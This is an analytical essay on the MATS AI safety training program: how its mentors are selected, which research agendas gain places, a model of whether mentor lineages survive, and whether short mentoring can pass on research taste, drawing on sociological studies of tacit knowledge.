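Timaeus was more independent of the mentor. While at MATS, Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training. According to his profile on MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, this led him to help organize two conferences, from which developmental interpretability emerged as a research agenda. In its launch announcement, however, Timaeus said it was contributing to an agenda established by Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne.

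Murfet is an expert in singular learning theory, which studies models, such as neural networks, in which many internal settings can produce the same behavior. Developmental interpretability applies this mathematics to the training process. The theory already existed, but using it as the basis of an alignment agenda was new. In a later summary, Murfet and his colleagues reported that their 2024 papers had confirmed key predictions of the theory and that they could now apply its methods to models with billions of parameters. This is their own assessment, but it indicates that the agenda lasted beyond its launch.

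Hubinger became one of Timaeus's advisers, so a mentor can help a former scholar's organization without supplying its ideas. MATS probably contributed by giving Hoogland time, contacts and a way into the field. He calls the program the turning point that set him up to become a technical AI safety researcher.

Refine can also be given a little credit for Timaeus, since Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of its five participants, was on Timaeus's core team at the launch. The team began planning in June 2023, about eight months after Refine ended. Shimi's count of zero out of five predates this, but including it might not have changed the count, because the agenda was mainly Murfet's.

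Apollo and Timaeus are also unusually successful, so they can't show how often scholars start new agendas. In August 2026, MATS reported that it had 631 alumni and that they had founded more than 30 initiatives. The number of initiatives is a poor measure of new agendas because some have no research agenda. For example, Kay Kozaronek's AI Safety Connect brings together diplomats and people who work on AI safety, and Thomas Larsen's Center for AI Policy did advocacy.

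### Should MATS train founders?

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that the field gives researchers too much status compared to people who build organizations. Applications from would-be scholars were growing 1.8-fold a year and those from mentors 2.2-fold, but the number of people working in AI safety research was growing only 1.25-fold. At that rate, the field would be about six times as large after eight years, but Kidd wanted it to grow 10- to 100-fold. New organizations could hire the people existing ones had no room for. Kidd acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he runs such an organization.

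Most of this is an argument for scaling up existing agendas. Kidd rejected the objection that the field lacks good ideas and listed several agendas he thought could absorb many more people. But if ideas turned out to be the bottleneck, he wanted more "agenda incubators like Refine", so he evidently didn't think Refine's first result was a reason to give up on the format.

Neel Nanda objected that founding an AI safety organization is very hard for people without experience in the field, because founders constantly have to judge what is worth doing, have no mentors to defer to, and often get no clear sign when they are wrong. He thought this was true even within an established agenda, and that most attempts to found interpretability organizations were doomed. Another commenter raised Apollo as a possible exception and asked whether it had anyone highly experienced at the start. Kidd answered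 that people learn to found organizations mainly by doing it, although he agreed that strong researchers should found research organizations.

Nanda's objection suggests that some deference is useful, because a founder who relies on no one can spend years on a bad idea, along with everyone they hire. Newcomers who rely too much on a mentor may still repeat the mentor's mistakes. In winter 2023-24, mentors judged that 77% of the 56 scholars they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 16%, or about nine people, could found a new AI safety research organization.

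MATS launched a founding track with its autumn 2026 cohort anyway. The track's page, *Founding and Field-Building*, argues that there are more promising ideas than "general managers" to carry them out. Shimi had started from nearly the opposite premise, that the field had too few ideas. The track is for people who want to launch organizations or help existing ones grow, so it may not lead to new research.

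How much freedom scholars get depends on the stream. A mentor from BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work in AI safety, gives scholars a week or two to decide what to build and plans at least two half-hour meetings a week. At Halcyon, which backs new organizations, scholars who are developing a product or organization have full freedom and a 45-minute meeting every other week, while generalists will mostly match people with organizations Halcyon supports. Scholars with Eleos AI Research, which studies the interests of AI systems, choose a project with their mentor, and it has to fit Eleos's priorities.

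Organizations founded by former scholars may also help train the next founders. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists Alex Holness-Tofts of Resolution as a mentor for winter 2027, and MATS counts Resolution among the organizations its alumni founded. A lineage could therefore form around how to build an organization, even if its members share no research agenda. The track's first cohort is still under way, so there are no results yet.

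In August 2026, MATS announced a separate program that is closer to what Shimi had in mind, a residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers, with up to 30 places a year. Its Incubation track is for people founding new research agendas or organizations, and MATS tells those who want to extend an existing agenda not to apply. Residents will have much more time than Refine's participants did, and at least one member of each team must have shown some ability to do research. But experienced researchers have usually had mentors already, so if Shimi was right about early mentorship, many will arrive with assumptions they picked up from those mentors.

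## Who decides which agendas get mentors and scholars?

A new agenda gets scholars at MATS only after the program accepts a mentor for it. Staff and funders influence that decision, but a panel of researchers chosen by the staff does most of the judging. Far more people now apply to mentor than MATS has room for, so for most agendas the obstacle is getting a mentor approved. A small agenda can still run short of mentors, and a rough calculation suggests that few mentors will be succeeded by former scholars who continue their work.

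### The chain of trust

In 2022, Ryan Kidd picked the mentors for the program's second cohort himself. On the podcast Into AI Safety, he recalled choosing researchers whose writing had influenced him and people around the Berkeley office where he worked. This later seemed to him a "very arbitrary way" to determine the future of the field. The program was about to double from 30 scholars to 60, and he thought the research directions a young field emphasizes have lasting effects.

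He replaced it with what MATS calls a chain of trust, in which staff who can't judge a research area themselves choose people who can. For the winter 2024-25 program, MATS says its staff listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30, and ended up with the 12 who were available. The advisors worked at safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmaking organizations.

People applying to mentor described their research, their mentoring experience, the projects they might supervise and how many scholars they expected to take. Advisors mostly rated applicants in areas they knew, on a scale from 1 to 10. They could also recommend a minimum and an ideal number of scholars for each applicant, state how confident they were, and declare conflicts of interest. The median applicant received four ratings, and all but one received at least three.

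The staff worked mainly from the average ratings. They generally accepted every applicant rated 7/10 or above. They also accepted some rated between 5/10 and 7/10 to make the research more diverse, partly because they suspected their sample of advisors was biased. They paid special attention to advisors who specialized in neglected areas when considering applicants in those areas. They then decided how many scholars each mentor could have, using the advisors' recommendations and, for returning mentors, ratings from earlier scholars and research managers. Finally, the mentors chose their scholars, who often chose their own projects.

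MATS set these thresholds partly to reach about 80 scholars, so the same rating might have been good enough in a year with more places. The staff also made an exception for one very prominent researcher who expressed interest late.

Averaging the ratings favors agendas that nobody on the panel dislikes. Suppose two advisors give an applicant a 9 and two others give a 4. The average is 6.5, so the applicant gets in only if the staff want more research of that kind, while someone with four 7s gets in automatically. New and contested agendas are probably the most likely to divide the panel. They can still get in under the rule for ratings between 5 and 7, but that rule returns the decision to the staff, who set up the panel because they weren't experts in every area.

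### Which agendas gained places

The table shows the results of this process. The last column is calculated from the first two. The applicants add up to 86 rather than 87 because MATS reported them that way.

| Track | Applicants | Accepted mentors | Scholars | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 24 (31%) | 61% |
| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 17 (22%) | 57% |
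| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 18 (23%) | 29% |
| Governance and strategy | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (10%) | 40% |
| Agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 10 (13%) | 40% |

The agency track covered research on ideal agents and how they interact, including agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and shard theory.

Interpretability had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate, while oversight and control had the highest acceptance rate. The advisors' specialties don't explain the difference, since six of the twelve worked on interpretability and six on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Advisors may have been stricter in an area with many strong applicants, or they may have thought the field already had enough interpretability research. MATS has not published the individual ratings, so we can't tell.

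Interpretability recovered somewhat when MATS assigned scholars, because its mentors got an average of 2.6 each, compared to 1.3 in governance. Governance had almost as many mentors as interpretability but fewer than half as many scholars, so counting only mentors would understate the difference between them.

Interpretability's share of scholars' research fell from 44% in winter 2023-24 to 23% a year later, with 35% planned for summer 2024. The categories may have changed slightly between cohorts, but that wouldn't explain such a large drop. A shortage of willing mentors doesn't explain it either, at least in the last of these cohorts, when MATS turned down 17 people who wanted to mentor in interpretability.

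### The dispute over anonymous advisors

At first, MATS published its advisors' fields and types of employer but not their names. One commenter objected that these statistics were too vague to show whether the advisors deserved trust, and that naming them would make someone accountable for their choices. MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent. It compared the arrangement to anonymous peer review, which lets people give honest assessments without fear of reprisals.

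The commenter pointed out that most peer review in the history of science was not anonymous, and he had a low opinion of anonymous review's record. As a compromise, he suggested letting advisors choose whether to be named publicly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also gives grants in AI safety, had given its recommenders that choice.

MATS later took up this idea and named ten of the twelve, as the other two had asked to stay anonymous. The ten included Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez, Marius Hobbhahn, Lee Sharkey and Buck Shlegeris, who leads work on AI control at Redwood Research. All ten advised MATS again for summer 2025, along with five new people.

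Three of the advisors, Nanda, Perez and Sharkey, have mentored at MATS, so people with agendas in the program were helping to decide who else got in. MATS disregarded advisors' ratings of themselves and required them to declare other conflicts of interest. But an advisor who believes their own approach is the most promising has no conflict to declare, and may still rate applicants who share it higher.

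Hobbhahn advised on the choice of mentors for winter 2024-25, only two years after being a scholar himself. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a participant in Refine, joined the panel for summer 2025. Former trainees can therefore affect which agendas continue without supervising anyone, and a record of mentors and scholars would miss this.

### What changed for 2026

By the time of the podcast interview, 275 people had applied to mentor in the summer program, evidently in 2026, and Kidd said MATS had to reject about 80% of them. The panel had grown to 30 advisors. MATS accepted roughly the top 10% of applicants outright, rejected the bottom 40%, and made its own decisions about the rest.

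If these figures are right, MATS accepted about 55 mentors, about 28 from the top tenth and about 27 from a middle group of about 138. The staff therefore chose roughly half the accepted mentors. For returning mentors, they looked at ratings from earlier scholars and MATS employees. For new mentors, they listed the agendas they thought deserved a boost, made sure some of these were represented, and then filled the remaining places on merit.

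A total of 55 is hard to reconcile with the 100 mentors MATS announced for that summer. The larger figure may include people who joined a shared stream without applying separately, though Kidd didn't explain the difference.

Kidd sees MATS as something like an index fund, supporting many agendas without a strong opinion about which will work. In Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he complained that the field has tended to concentrate on whichever agendas looked best at the time. The index fund comparison is slightly off, since an ordinary index fund invests most in the companies that are already largest, whereas MATS sets places aside for less popular agendas. Doing so works against the crowding out that Randall Collins's law of small numbers describes.

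MATS has also become more involved in choosing scholars, since its central review now narrows the pool before mentors choose. Other changes have increased the supply of mentors. Around the start of 2026, Kidd said that MATS had just launched its first open round of mentor applications, and it is now taking applications for both winter and summer 2027. The program has moved to three cohorts a year, so a mentor it rejects for one season can apply again within months.

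Funders have a less direct role. Kidd deliberately built the panel from the kind of experts Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) consulted about its own grants. The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, worried that this meant choosing mentors to please a funder. Kidd rejected this. He said that the foundation had discussed research directions with MATS more in the early days, but that it now trusts the process and MATS doesn't consult it about mentors. According to Kidd, some of MATS's other funders have been more selective about the research they support.

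Even so, a funder's views can affect which mentors are chosen without a veto if its usual experts are on the panel. If these experts consider a researcher's agenda hopeless, the researcher may struggle to get a grant and may also be turned down as a mentor for the same reasons, possibly by the same people.

### Are mentors really scarce?

MATS has often described mentors as hard to find. Kidd has written that producing a researcher often requires an apprenticeship with "a scarce group of mentors", and on the podcast he still called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety.

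The number of people applying to mentor suggests that MATS has more willing mentors than it can use. For winter 2024-25, 87 people applied and asked for a total of 223 scholars, almost three for each of the roughly 80 places MATS expected to have. For summer 2025, the number of applicants rose to 115. MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% in winter 2026.

Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, but Kidd estimated that at least 100 of the people MATS turned down, and perhaps 150, were above its standard for mentors. He has passed their names on to other programs. If he was describing the summer 2026 round, his estimate amounts to between 45% and 68% of the rejected applicants.

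The overall limit was therefore the number of places, which depends largely on money. In 2024, MATS put the cost of each additional scholar at $24,400. At that price, the other 143 scholars whom mentors asked for in winter 2024-25 would have cost about $3.5 million, assuming MATS could find suitable people and the cost per scholar didn't rise as the program grew.

Kidd's claim is more convincing if it refers to the time of experienced mentors. In a MATS survey of alumni, the less valuable mentors generally had very little time for their scholars or less mentoring experience. And after turning away dozens of applicants for winter 2024-25, MATS still ended up with 77 scholars instead of its target of 80. Some of the mentors it had accepted took fewer scholars than it offered them, and it couldn't add enough others to make up the difference.

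An agenda can also lose a mentor who has no time. Evan Hubinger was not going to mentor in summer 2026 because he was too busy. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that Hubinger had probably done more than anyone else at MATS to connect theory with experiments. MATS could easily give his places to another good researcher, but that person probably would not have the same agenda.

For a while, MATS struggled to find governance mentors. For summer 2023, it approached seven researchers in governance and strategy, and only one was interested. It tried again that winter with little success. In 2024, critics argued that MATS was neglecting policy and training people mainly for the large AI companies. Kidd replied that the limiting factor was a lack of available mentors. Other fellowships already employed many of the people MATS wanted, and some may not have wanted to be associated with Berkeley's AI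 safety scene. MATS contacted another 25 researchers, and seven new people were interested.

By winter 2024-25, MATS had received 15 applications to mentor in governance and strategy, and it accepted six. Within about 18 months, governance had gone from having too few volunteers to having more than MATS would take. The critics were right that the choice of mentors shapes what scholars work on, but in 2023 MATS had few governance volunteers to choose from.

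### Agent foundations, a small agenda

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Only one of the twelve advisors for winter 2024-25 worked on it. MATS grouped it with three other kinds of research in the agency track and didn't publish separate numbers for each. If it made up a quarter of the track, it would have had one or two mentors and two or three scholars.

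The panel doesn't seem to have been especially hard on such work, since it accepted 40% of agency-track applicants, close to the overall rate of 44%. But an agenda with only one or two mentors can disappear from the program because a mentor changes jobs or has a busy year.

Something similar happened at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where several people had worked on an empirical form of agent foundations. The institute then moved toward technical governance, which deals with practical questions such as how to verify that AI developers follow rules. The old agenda lost several possible mentors at once, without anyone having to reject it. One of the researchers, the former MATS scholar Peter Barnett, took up the new work. Kidd was excited about that work but would have liked the earlier research to continue.

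Newcomers can find it hard to get into this kind of research too. One would-be applicant with no technical background looked for a mentor who would let them spend the program just thinking about intelligence, but most of the mentors they found seemed to want help testing specific hypotheses.

MATS has kept a place for agent foundations in its current theory track, which it says also includes streams on formal models of trust and agency and on the welfare of AI systems. MATS describes the track as meant for lasting conceptual progress rather than experiments on today's models. For summer 2025, it added to its panel Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton, who have both mentored scholars in research on cooperation between AI systems. These decisions protect theoretical work from competing directly with empirical agendas, but they can't supply experienced mentors in fields that have hardly any.

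### How many successors does a mentor need?

An agenda's reproduction number, R, is the average number of new mentors carrying it on that each existing mentor produces. It can be calculated as

R = scholars per mentor × share who become mentors × share of those who keep the agenda

Suppose a mentor takes three scholars in each of four cohorts, for a total of 12. If 10% of them become mentors and half of those keep the agenda, R, the average number of successors per mentor, is 12 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.6. Ten mentors would then have six successors, who would have three or four of their own. The lineage would shrink with every generation unless outsiders joined.

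A steady supply of outsiders can keep such an agenda going indefinitely. If m new mentors join from elsewhere in each generation, the number of mentors, M, settles where

M = 0.6M + m, so M = m ÷ 0.4

With two outsiders per generation, there would always be about five mentors. The agenda would survive, but mostly as a series of short lineages, each started by an outsider.

If 20% of scholars become mentors, R rises to 1.2 and the agenda grows on average. But a lineage that starts with a single mentor can still die out by chance. Suppose the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when many people each have a small, independent chance of doing it. The probability that a mentor has no successors is e<sup>−1.2</sup>, or about 30%.

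Lineages can also die out later. Let s be the probability that a lineage with one founder eventually disappears. This happens only if the lineages of all the founder's successors disappear too, which gives

s = e<sup>−R(1 − s)</sup>

When R is 1.2, s is about 0.69. More than two thirds of such lineages would end, even though the average one grows.

An agenda with several founders is much less likely to die out. If the founders' lineages were independent, the chance that all of them would die out would be 0.69 raised to the power of the number of founders. That is about 47% for two founders and about 7% for seven, the number of interpretability mentors in winter 2024-25. The true risk is higher because mentors in the same agenda often depend on the same employers and funders, as the change at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute showed.

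The number of scholars matters as much as the other two factors. With 12 scholars and half of new mentors keeping the agenda, one scholar in six has to become a mentor for R to reach 1. A mentor like Nanda, who has had about 60 scholars, would have an R of 3 even if only 10% became mentors. At the same rates, someone who takes one scholar in each of four cohorts would have an R of 0.2. So advisors who recommend how many scholars a mentor should have also influence how likely the agenda is to continue.

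Advisors influence the second factor as well, because former scholars who want to mentor at MATS need the panel's approval. If 30% of former scholars applied at some point and MATS accepted one in five, only 6% would become mentors and R would fall to 0.36. Former scholars may do better than other applicants, since the staff already know them and they can apply more than once.

### How many mentors are former scholars?

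MATS doesn't appear to publish the share of its mentors who are former scholars. *Where do MATS alumni go?* covers employers, funding and publications, but not whether alumni supervise anyone. The alumni and mentor totals MATS gave in August 2026 don't show how many people were both.

At least two of the 23 mentors that MATS listed for winter 2023-24, or about 9%, were former scholars: Jessica Rumbelow and Jesse Hoogland. Nina Panickssery has also returned to mentor, and MATS describes Hobbhahn as an "alum and mentor". These four were among the roughly 157 people who took part in the first four programs, so at least 2.5% of those early scholars later mentored at MATS. The real figure is probably a good deal higher, since nobody has compiled a full list.

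MATS had 527 alumni when it announced its autumn 2026 cohort, and about 100 mentors that summer. If half of those mentors were former scholars, a little over 9% of alumni would be mentoring, close to the 10% that gave an R of 0.6 in the model. Even if all the mentors were former scholars, the share of alumni mentoring would fall just short of the 20% in the model's more optimistic case.

This comparison is unfair to recent alumni, who have had little time to become mentors, and it leaves out people who mentor in some seasons but not others. Kidd says that MATS deliberately selects people who could soon lead research and supervise others, and that many alumni have mentored at SPAR or AI Safety Camp, two other programs for newcomers, some while they were still at MATS. A lineage can therefore continue outside MATS, where the panel has no say in it.

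Matching the names of past mentors and alumni, cohort by cohort, would give the real share fairly quickly. Finding out how many returning mentors kept their own mentor's agenda would take longer. Among the best-known cases, Arthur Conmy and Alex Cloud stayed closer to their mentors' topics than Hobbhahn and Hoogland did. The model's assumption that half of new mentors keep the agenda is therefore plausible, but four prominent people are not a representative sample.

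## Can a short program pass on what a long apprenticeship does?

A former scholar who returns as a mentor can pass on only what they have learned. Techniques and contacts seem easy to pick up in a few months. It is less clear that scholars can develop research taste that quickly, because people who study science have long credited that kind of judgment to apprenticeship. They argue convincingly that learners need personal contact with someone who has the skill, but much less convincingly that the contact has to last for years. Nobody appears to have tested whether scholars' taste improves at MATS.

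### The case for apprenticeship

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he argued that people can do many things they can't fully describe, so written instructions can't teach these skills completely. The learner has to watch and imitate someone who has them. This argument covers what kind of contact a learner needs but not how much.

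In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins (not Randall Collins, who studied philosophers) looked for tacit knowledge in physics laboratories. A Canadian defense laboratory had announced the first TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, in early 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several groups had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone from there.

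In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave an example of what a visit could teach. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, but then the wire to the top electrode would be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had seen another laboratory's laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

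Most of this contact was brief. Only four of the twelve links through which laboratories learned to build the laser involved someone moving for a long period. Laboratories often needed several visits, and the number depended partly on how much expertise they already had.

The experts didn't know everything that mattered either. One laboratory was given equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to follow them very precisely, and it found the machining impossible. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminum banister rail, which worked. More time with the experts might only have reinforced the mistaken belief that the shape had to be so precise.

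In a later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Harry Collins followed physicists at the University of Glasgow who were trying to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q. The Q indicates how long a crystal rings after it is struck. For about 20 years, a team in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million, but nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million.

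The Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. The Moscow physicist returned to Glasgow in June 1999 and worked with them for 90 hours in a week, and this time they measured a value of more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

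Some of what they learned was simple but hard to guess. The visitor hung the crystals on very fine silk thread, which he sometimes greased by running it across his nose or behind his ear. The leader of the Glasgow group thought patience was the most important lesson. His group used to accept a value once several runs agreed, but the visitor would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed one. This judgment about when a result is good enough is the closest thing to research taste in either study.

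Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on through personal contact. The middle column of the table follows his account of the sapphire experiment, though he often lists an item under more than one kind. The last column is only an illustration.

| Kind of knowledge | In the sapphire experiment | Possible equivalent at MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed: experts leave it out of their publications | How good a vacuum trial runs need | Experiments that failed and never reached a paper |
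| Mismatched salience: the expert doesn't think to mention it and the learner doesn't know to ask | How short to make the thread | Which simple method to try first |
| Ostensive: people can show it but not describe it | How much grease to use | What a suspicious result looks like on a graph |
| Unrecognized: the learner copies a habit and neither person notices that it matters | Details of how to clamp the thread | When to drop an idea |
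| Uncognized: people do it without knowing how | Nothing, because both groups already shared it | A sense of which questions matter |

In his account, only uncognized knowledge, such as the ability to speak one's native language, requires an apprenticeship. Whether a short program can pass on research taste therefore depends largely on what that taste consists of. A few weeks beside a good researcher could pass on a lot of it if it is mostly habits and warnings, but it probably takes much longer if it is more like fluency in a language.

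The best-known evidence that masters pass on taste as well as technique comes from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates for *Scientific Elite* (1977). The laureates told her that they had learned standards and judgment from their masters more than facts. They were well placed to say what great scientists value, but they were recalling their training after it had turned out well. Other pupils may have spent just as long with the same masters and learned much less. The interviews also don't compare short apprenticeships with long ones, so they can't show how long it takes to learn a master's standards.

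### The argument that short mentoring weakens lineages

Critics of mass mentoring could build an argument on this work:

1. Newcomers acquire research taste only through long contact with someone who has it.
2. MATS scholars have little contact with their mentors.
3. Nothing else at MATS supplies the taste that mentors have no time to pass on.
4. Scholars therefore leave without much of their mentor's taste, and those who become mentors have less to pass on.

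A typical scholar gets only 10 to 24 hours with the mentor during the main program. The Moscow physicist spent four to nine times as long with the Glasgow group in a single week. A doctoral student who met an adviser for one hour a week, 40 weeks a year, would have 200 hours of meetings after five years.

The kind of contact also differs. The Glasgow physicists watched their visitor work, whereas MATS mentors and scholars mostly meet to talk. In MATS's summer 2023 survey, about half of the scholars said their mentor discussed only the high-level details of their project. A scholar who never sees the mentor run an experiment has little chance to copy habits that neither of them has noticed.

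However, taste may be easier to learn through conversation than laboratory technique is. Researchers exercise much of their taste in conversation, when they decide which experiment to run next or which result to distrust. A scholar who hears a mentor reject three plans and explain why is observing that taste directly.

The claim that taste requires long contact is weaker, because neither of Harry Collins's studies supports it. Experienced physicists learned difficult techniques through repeated visits, and the whole exchange between Moscow and Glasgow took three working weeks spread over about a year. If taste works the same way, a program could do well with a few periods of intense contact, separated by time for scholars to try things and fail.

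Still, these physicists had advantages that many MATS scholars lack. They had years of training, needed to learn only one procedure, and could tell whether they had learned it by whether their laser worked. It can take years to find out whether a research problem was a good choice, so a scholar could easily leave after twelve weeks without seeing how any major decision, their own or their mentor's, turned out.

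Some lessons in taste come faster than others. When Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels tested sparse autoencoders under Neel Nanda, they repeatedly saw promising results disappear once they tried a stronger baseline. That one project taught them to distrust early success. It takes longer to learn which research agendas will still seem worthwhile in five years, and even an experienced mentor may not know.

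### Can other people make up for a busy mentor?

MATS surrounds scholars with other people who might supply what a mentor doesn't. The laser study gives some reason to doubt that all of them can. In *Changing Order* (1985), Harry Collins added that no scientist had succeeded in building a laser with the help of a go-between who hadn't built one himself. By analogy, another newcomer can help a scholar with software or point out a gap in an argument, but probably can't pass on judgment that neither of them has.

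Some scholars arrive with research experience, though, and can teach their peers a good deal. Scholars also have more chance to learn from one another than the British laser builders did. The universities in that study saw each other as competitors and shared little. One laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by asking another how it had made its electrodes. Nobody reported being refused a visit outright, but some laboratories answered questions without volunteering anything, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. At MATS, a scholar who shares an office with people from other streams can overhear answers to questions they hadn't thought to ask.

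Harry Collins later argued that an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any individual, according to Taber's (2013) review of his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. People acquire it by taking part in that society. If taste is partly of this kind, scholars could absorb the AI safety community's sense of which problems matter from seminars, lunches and arguments in the office, even if their mentor is away.

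But in that case scholars would be learning the community's taste more than their mentor's. This could be good for their research and still weaken lineages, because scholars from different streams would leave with much the same standards. It would also expose every stream to the community's blind spots. Mentors with unusual taste have the most to teach that scholars can't learn elsewhere, and they probably need the most time to teach it.

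Research managers are a more direct substitute for the mentor's time. Before MATS introduced them, scholars could get help from coaches. In the summer 2023 survey, MATS asked whether mentors would give more support if scholars asked for it, and 55% of those who answered said "probably not" or "definitely not." So the coaches were often providing help that scholars couldn't have got from their mentors.

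The median scholar who used the coaching thought it had added eight productive hours over eight weeks, and the average estimate was 22. Productivity is different from taste, because a scholar can work efficiently on a bad idea. A manager with research experience may recognize a bad idea, but one who mostly helps with planning will make the scholar faster at whatever the mentor has approved.

The extension gives scholars more time but usually less contact with their mentor. It could still improve their taste, because they also learn from the results of their own decisions. Someone who chooses an experiment in the second month and sees it fail in the sixth gets useful feedback even without an expert's help. According to MATS, some mentors speed this up by telling scholars to change direction often and worry less about producing a paper. A scholar who tries six small ideas gets more practice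 at choosing than one who spends the whole program on a single project, though they may have less to show an employer.

### Scholars who arrive with some taste

Many scholars have some research training before MATS. In summer 2023, 23% had or were pursuing a doctorate, 40% had or were pursuing a master's degree, and 37% had at most a bachelor's degree. For the doctoral group, MATS may be more like a visit to another laboratory than an apprenticeship. They already know how to run a project and mainly need to learn what is different about AI safety.

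This would fit both of Harry Collins's studies, in which people who already had relevant expertise learned from brief contact. It also suggests that the same program will do less for new bachelor's graduates. Cohort averages could hide this difference. MATS could look for it by comparing scholars with and without a doctorate in the same stream, although mentors may spend more time with those who need more help.

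Another possibility is that MATS finds people who already have good taste instead of producing it. It assesses applicants' taste, which suggests it is trying to do this. If the assessment works, scholars could do excellent research after very little mentoring. That would resolve the worry about the quality of their work, but not the worry about lineages, because a mentor who selects people with good judgment hasn't necessarily passed anything on to them.

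Selection and teaching probably work together. Someone who already has a little research taste can learn more from an hour with an expert, because they know which questions to ask. Harry Collins found that visitors to laser laboratories often missed crucial details that nobody had thought to point out, and a better-prepared visitor would presumably miss fewer.

### What scholars say they gained

In summer 2023, 61% of scholars told MATS that at least half the value of the program came from their mentor. Many of the others still gave their mentors good reviews, but they gave more credit to their peers and the wider research community in Berkeley. MATS also found that scholars who had published tended to credit their mentor with a larger share of the value. Good mentoring may have helped them publish, or success may have made them more generous with credit.

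The same survey is the nearest thing to a measure of taste that MATS has published. MATS divided taste into two abilities and asked scholars to rate how much each had improved, on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was 6.9 for the ability to change research direction on their own as results come in, and 5.9 for the ability to develop a theory of change. The average for technical skills was 7.2. The differences are small, and only the question about technical skills asked scholars to compare their progress with what they would have learned that summer without MATS.

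The 2025 alumni survey is harder to interpret. *Where do MATS alumni go?* concludes that alumni credit professional connections and a stronger résumé more often than skills, but its table puts research or technical skill slightly ahead of a stronger résumé and well ahead of connections. The conclusion makes more sense if we group the résumé, connections and mentors' references together, which gives 75 mentions against 32 for skill, although this may count some alumni more than once because they could give several answers. Either way, the survey combined research and technical skill in one option, so someone who had learned to debug code would have ticked the same box as someone who had learned to choose a problem.

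Taste would be hard to detect even with a better questionnaire, because people who learn something without noticing can't report when they learned it or from whom. In the laser study, Collins gave the example of a pupil who can sensibly say that Mr. Jones taught him to solve equations in the third week of January 1947. The pupil can't say in which week anyone taught him to use symbols, although he needed that ability too.

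Faulty memory makes this worse. Collins quotes a physicist who said that many people forget within six months who gave them an idea. He also cites a warning by another sociologist, Diana Crane, that scientists may over-report contact with prestigious people and forget the less prestigious ones. A scholar with a famous mentor could therefore credit the mentor with something learned from another scholar at lunch. A scholar could also give a mentor too little credit, having copied the mentor's habits so thoroughly that they now seem like common sense.

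A scholar may also become more confident without developing better taste. Adopting the mentor's opinions will make it easier to judge research ideas, and the scholar may honestly report that their taste has improved, since deference could feel much like taste. But if the mentor's opinions are wrong, the scholar's judgments will be quicker but no more accurate.

A better test would ask scholars, at the start and end of the program, to read descriptions of unfinished projects from other streams and estimate how likely each was to produce a useful result. Their mentors and some applicants who narrowly missed a place would do the same. A year or two later, reviewers who hadn't seen the predictions would judge the results. If the scholars' predictions became more accurate than the applicants', their taste had probably improved. If they only moved closer to their mentors' predictions, the mentors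 had passed on opinions. This would test only one part of taste, since judging other people's ideas is easier than coming up with good ones.

### Do students learn less in large groups?

Experts' time was scarce in the laser network too. One of the inventors told Harry Collins that his development program had stopped for a full year because so many people wanted him at conferences and lectures. If students depend on a mentor's attention, those who share it with many others should do worse.

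*Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that students from larger groups were less likely to stay in academia, as were students of more productive mentors. Among those who stayed, students from larger groups tended to do better. Roberta Sinatra, one of the researchers, had earlier pointed out to Chemistry World that the study of future prizewinners' students left out people who dropped out early, the group her own study was designed around.

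Accounts of the study give different figures, mainly because some describe the published paper and others describe an earlier preprint, *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022). The table also draws on Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia*, which covers the preprint, and Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers*, which summarizes a news report on the published paper.

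| Source | Scientists in the data | Survival of students from large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues (preprint) | 309,654 | 30–40% lower in the 1990s |
| Physics World (on the preprint) | 309,654 | 33%, against 61% from small groups, in physics in 1990 |
| Slashdot (on the published paper) | 1.5 million | 38–48% lower from the 1980s to 1995 |

The larger sample agrees with the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025). The gap in physics is 28 percentage points, or a 46% lower rate. All three sources therefore point to a large difference, although readers could mistake "40% lower" in a headline for 40 percentage points.

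In the preprint, a student's group is everyone their mentor trained within five years of the student's graduation, including the student. For each graduation year, the top quarter of students by group size count as being from big groups and the bottom quarter as being from small ones. "Survival" means training at least one student within 25 years, much like the measure of success that Liénard and colleagues used. Xing and colleagues got similar results when they defined survival by students' later publications instead.

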